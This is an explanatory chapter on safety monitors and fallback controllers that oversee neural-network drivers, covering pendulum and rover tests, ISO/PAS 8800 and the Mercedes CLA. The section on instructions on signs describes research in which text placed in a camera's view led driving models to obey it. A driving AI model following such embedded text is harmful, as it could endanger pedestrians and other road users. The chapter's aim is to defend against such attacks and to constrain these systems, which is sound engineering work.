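The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm and a rod turns freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the rod upright by moving the arm. The team had trained a tiny network, with 769 parameters, in simulation. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain sent the network the measured angles and speeds and read back a motor command.

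The monitor calculated an instability index,

$$I = \mathbf{x}^{T} P\, \mathbf{x}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ contains the two angles and their speeds, and $P$ is a fixed table of numbers. The team chose $P$ so that the fallback could recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1, and gave control back to the network only once it had fallen below 0.1. This gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. The monitor also checked that the network's output was fresh, so a frozen network could not leave its last command in force as a dead task could on the Camry.

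The second machine was a small wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. The safe domain read the lidar and sent three distances to the network, which returned a speed and a rate of turn. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones around obstacles. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

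| Machine | Disturbance or fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | A push | The network was losing balance, the fallback recovered it, and the network resumed |
| Rover | A constant command of about 3 m/s towards a wall | The zones slowed and stopped it before the wall |
| Rover | A cardboard box thrown in its path | It began a safety stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Rover | A simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands | It weaved, the monitor limited its speed several times, and it finished without a safety stop |

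These results confirm that the switch works, but the paper illustrates each test with individual runs and gives no failure rate. The simulated attacker could change only one number, through an input that the team had added for the purpose. Nesti and colleagues admit that this might not be a proper cyberattack. The experiment did not include an attempt to break through the hypervisor, which an intruder in the rich domain would have to defeat.

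In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the slowest complete exchange with the network took 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds, so a slightly larger network might often have missed its deadline. Sha's rule also requires the monitor to check the state to which the next command would lead, but the pendulum's monitor checked only the current state. The team considered this acceptable because its estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the omission caused no problems in the tests. On a machine that can leave the region in one step, the omission would invalidate the guarantee.

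On the rover, the team ran Linux in the safe domain as well, because the rover needed existing drivers for its sensors and motors. This Linux installation had no internet access and few services, but it was far more complicated than the small real-time system that ran the pendulum's fallback. The paper reports that the robot software running on it sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The rover was therefore more realistic than the pendulum, but its safe domain was harder to verify.

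### What the network may read, command and change

Least privilege still applies to a neural network that must steer the vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda on such controllers, treats the network's output as a proposal whose effect on the vehicle always depends on the monitor. A designer can express this dependence as specific permissions.

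The network should be able to read sensor data but not alter the monitor's copy. On the rover, the lidar distances went through a memory buffer that the network's domain could read but not write, and the network's commands returned through another buffer with the opposite permissions. If both domains could write to the first buffer, a fault in the network's software could change the distance the monitor relied on.

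Limits on the network's outputs should depend on the vehicle's state. A car that follows a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. If the designer allows at most 3 m/s², the tightest curve the network may request has a radius of 8.3 metres at 5 m/s, which is useful for parking, and 133 metres at 20 m/s. A fixed limit on the radius would either prevent parking or permit a dangerous swerve on a fast road.

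The network should also have no power to update the monitor or to switch itself back on. The maker must sign updates to the network, but a signature does not show that the new version drives well. Simplex helps because the proof for the monitor and fallback does not depend on how the network works. Engineers can therefore replace the network without repeating the proof, provided that the new version cannot accelerate harder or do anything else that the switching calculation excludes. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers safely.

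The proof covers only the hazards that the monitor checks, so a new network still needs its own testing. The maker can first run the network in customers' cars without letting it control them, and compare its commands with the old version's.

### Instructions on signs

Anyone who can put up a sign can also give input to the neural network through its camera. Some driving models combine vision with language, so they can read text in a scene and use it in their decisions. This helps with a sign such as "Road closed ahead", but the model, like a voice assistant, may also follow text that it should ignore.

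In 2025 researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested this weakness in several kinds of robot, including driving systems. They placed signs with short commands in the cameras' view. In many trials, both in simulation and with a small robotic vehicle, the model followed the text even when the scene called for a different action. The trials do not show how often such a sign would mislead a production car, which may combine the model with maps, other sensors and fixed rules.

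An attack that uses text on a sign does not require access to the car's networks, and no gateway or signature can block it, because the image is genuine. Training can make the model less likely to follow the text, but a designer cannot list every misleading sentence in advance. Text does not affect a lidar monitor that measures only distances, so the monitor can still brake if a sign causes the model to drive on while people are crossing.

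The monitor cannot help if the sign sends the car down an empty road that it should not enter. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving monitors check for collisions, the edges of the road and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. It proposes also checking whether a command would take the car into a restricted area or leave it unable to complete its trip. The monitor needs a map and a route that the network cannot change to make these checks.

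### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components whose errors could make a road vehicle unsafe. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. The second problem is typical of neural networks, which can misidentify a pedestrian even when their hardware and code work correctly.

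The document asks the maker to do the following:

- Derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the whole vehicle.
- Specify the data for training and testing, and check them for errors and gaps.
- Analyse how the component could give unsafe outputs, and reduce the risk through its design or through the system around it.
- Test the component against its requirements, and monitor it after release.
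- Collect the evidence in a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

For example, a requirement to detect pedestrians outside crosswalks would have led Uber to check that its car's training and test data contained enough of them. ISO/PAS 8800 allows a maker to use a monitor as one of the measures in its safety argument, but does not require Simplex.

Tests alone require a great deal of data. Suppose the requirement is that the network misses no more than one pedestrian in a million. To support this with 95% confidence, the maker needs about three million independent encounters without a single miss:

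$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

Retraining produces a different network, so the maker can't simply reuse the old result. A verified monitor reduces this burden, because the network no longer has to meet the whole requirement by itself.

### A learned driver and a rule-based one in the Mercedes CLA

Mercedes-Benz and the chip maker NVIDIA have paired an AI driving system with a conventional one in a production car, the electric CLA. The car's driver-assistance system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can steer, brake and accelerate through city traffic along a navigation route. NVIDIA says the AI and conventional systems run in parallel. The "end-to-end" AI system, trained to go from sensor data to driving decisions, does the core driving, while the conventional system provides redundancy and "safety guardrails". According to NVIDIA, the AI system runs Alpamayo, a model that combines vision,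 language and driving actions, and the conventional system's perception and planning are safety-certified.

At a trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system in "a circumstance that I'm not very confident in" (TechInformed, *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*, 2026).

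This resembles Sha's Simplex, but it tests confidence, whereas a Simplex monitor checks whether the fallback can still recover. The 42.5-metre limit applies however confident the network is. A network can be confidently wrong, and Nesti and colleagues note that small malicious changes to an image can produce a wrong output with a very high confidence score. In this remark, Huang doesn't explain how the evaluator measures confidence or whether it also applies fixed limits like the stopping distance. If it relies mainly on the AI system's own confidence, it will miss high-confidence errors, which matter most. If the conventional system checks every planned path against its own list of obstacles, the design is much closer to Sha's.

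The driver also supervises the car. La Rocco explains in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the system is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Mercedes had also used the term "Level 2++", which is not an official category. *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026), a German trade report, reports that drivers may take their hands off the wheel and can adjust the steering without switching the system off. Drivers can therefore easily make small corrections, but an inattentive driver is still not a reliable backup, as the Uber crash showed.

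There is little independent evidence on how well the two systems work together. On La Rocco's test drive through central Berlin in October 2026, the car handled delivery bikes, crossing pedestrians and a manoeuvring lorry without anyone having to intervene. But it once turned right so fast that a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. Neither the AI system nor the guardrails prevented this, perhaps because no collision was imminent. One ride cannot show how often the fallback acts or whether it acts in time.

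It is also unclear how many customers have the system. La Rocco reported that it had already started in China and North America, with early access in Stuttgart and Munich planned for the end of 2026. A month later, Stevens (2026) still called it "upcoming" in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*. The Chinese version came from a partnership with another company, Momenta, so its record would be weak evidence about NVIDIA's design.

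### Sensors that both systems share

A fallback controller cannot correct an error in data that it shares with the network. According to Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*, the CLA's 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors all feed one central NVIDIA processing unit. NVIDIA says the design has redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, including different kinds of sensors and redundant hardware. These claims don't establish whether the conventional system could detect a stopped truck if low sun blinded the front cameras. It might detect the truck by radar, but many radar systems have trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a bridge or road sign.

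The rover had a similar weakness because its network and monitor used the same lidar distances. The monitor protected the rover from errors in the network but not from errors in the lidar. For example, a glass door that let the laser through could have misled both the network and the monitor.

Even if only a small share of failures have a common cause, they can account for most of the cases in which both the network and the monitor fail, as with two redundant steering channels. A maker that argues under ISO/PAS 8800 that the monitor compensates for the network's errors therefore has to test the two both together and separately in glare, fog and heavy rain.

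Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use the output of an unverified network. Bansal and colleagues' design lets the monitor use the lane markings that the network detects, so that it need not brake for an object beside the lane, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results. Their definition still counts the two as independent when they use the same sensor. If glare on a camera hides a pedestrian from the network and also shifts the detected lane markings, the lidar may detect the pedestrian but the monitor may place them outside the car's lane. A designer should therefore check for shared sensors as well as for links between the programs.

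### Switching when nothing is wrong

A cautious monitor can make a car almost unusable by braking in ordinary traffic. At 20 m/s, a driver who keeps the commonly recommended two-second gap is 40 metres behind the car ahead. A monitor that brakes within 42.5 metres of a stopped obstacle would brake at that gap if it treated the car ahead as stopped.

The monitor can allow for the other car's movement. If that car is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres to stop, and the required gap falls to about 17.5 metres. But the monitor now needs a reliable measurement of the other car's speed, and the smaller gap is enough only if that car stops by braking. Each assumption that prevents needless braking also removes some situations from the guarantee. For example, if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry, it stops in a much shorter distance, and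 a gap of 17.5 metres is too small.

Perception Simplex can only order a full stop. Bansal and colleagues write that this caution can substantially reduce performance even when the network has made no error. In their newer design, the monitor first sends the network the limit its plan broke, such as "no closer than this line", and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check. Otherwise, the monitor orders a full stop. With this design, the car might steer smoothly around a parked van instead of braking in front of it.

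The safety proof is short because the car carries out only the monitor's own safe action or a plan that has passed the check. The proof assumes that the check is sound and that a safe action is always available. During a second attempt that takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels at least 4 metres, so the monitor has to request the attempt before the car reaches the switching distance.

### Vehicles that cannot safely stop

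On the road, there is often no safe action to fall back on. A car that stops in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than one that continues. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, but because it had misclassified the collision, it then tried to pull over to reduce risk. This fallback manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet and added to her injuries.

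A stop that is harmless for one car can also cause trouble when many cars stop at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Testing one car at a time will not reveal this problem.

Ships cannot stop quickly, and a monitor that responds to a doubtful steering command only by stopping the engine leaves the ship drifting. For example, a ship that is travelling at 15 knots and slows at 0.02 m/s² needs about 1.5 kilometres and more than six minutes to stop, and its rudder loses effect as it slows. If a current of 2 knots then carries it towards a shoal one nautical mile away, it runs aground in half an hour.

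The fallback therefore has to keep controlling the ship, just as the Boeing 777's secondary controller keeps flying an aircraft that cannot stop in the air. In open water, holding the heading and slowing down may be enough until an officer takes over, and engineers can verify a controller that does only this. Near a coast or in traffic, the fallback also needs data on water depth and the movements of other ships, which makes it nearly as complicated as the software it replaces. Designers can avoid this complexity by limiting where the network may steer. In a narrow channel, the network should steer only while an officer on the bridge is ready to take the wheel.
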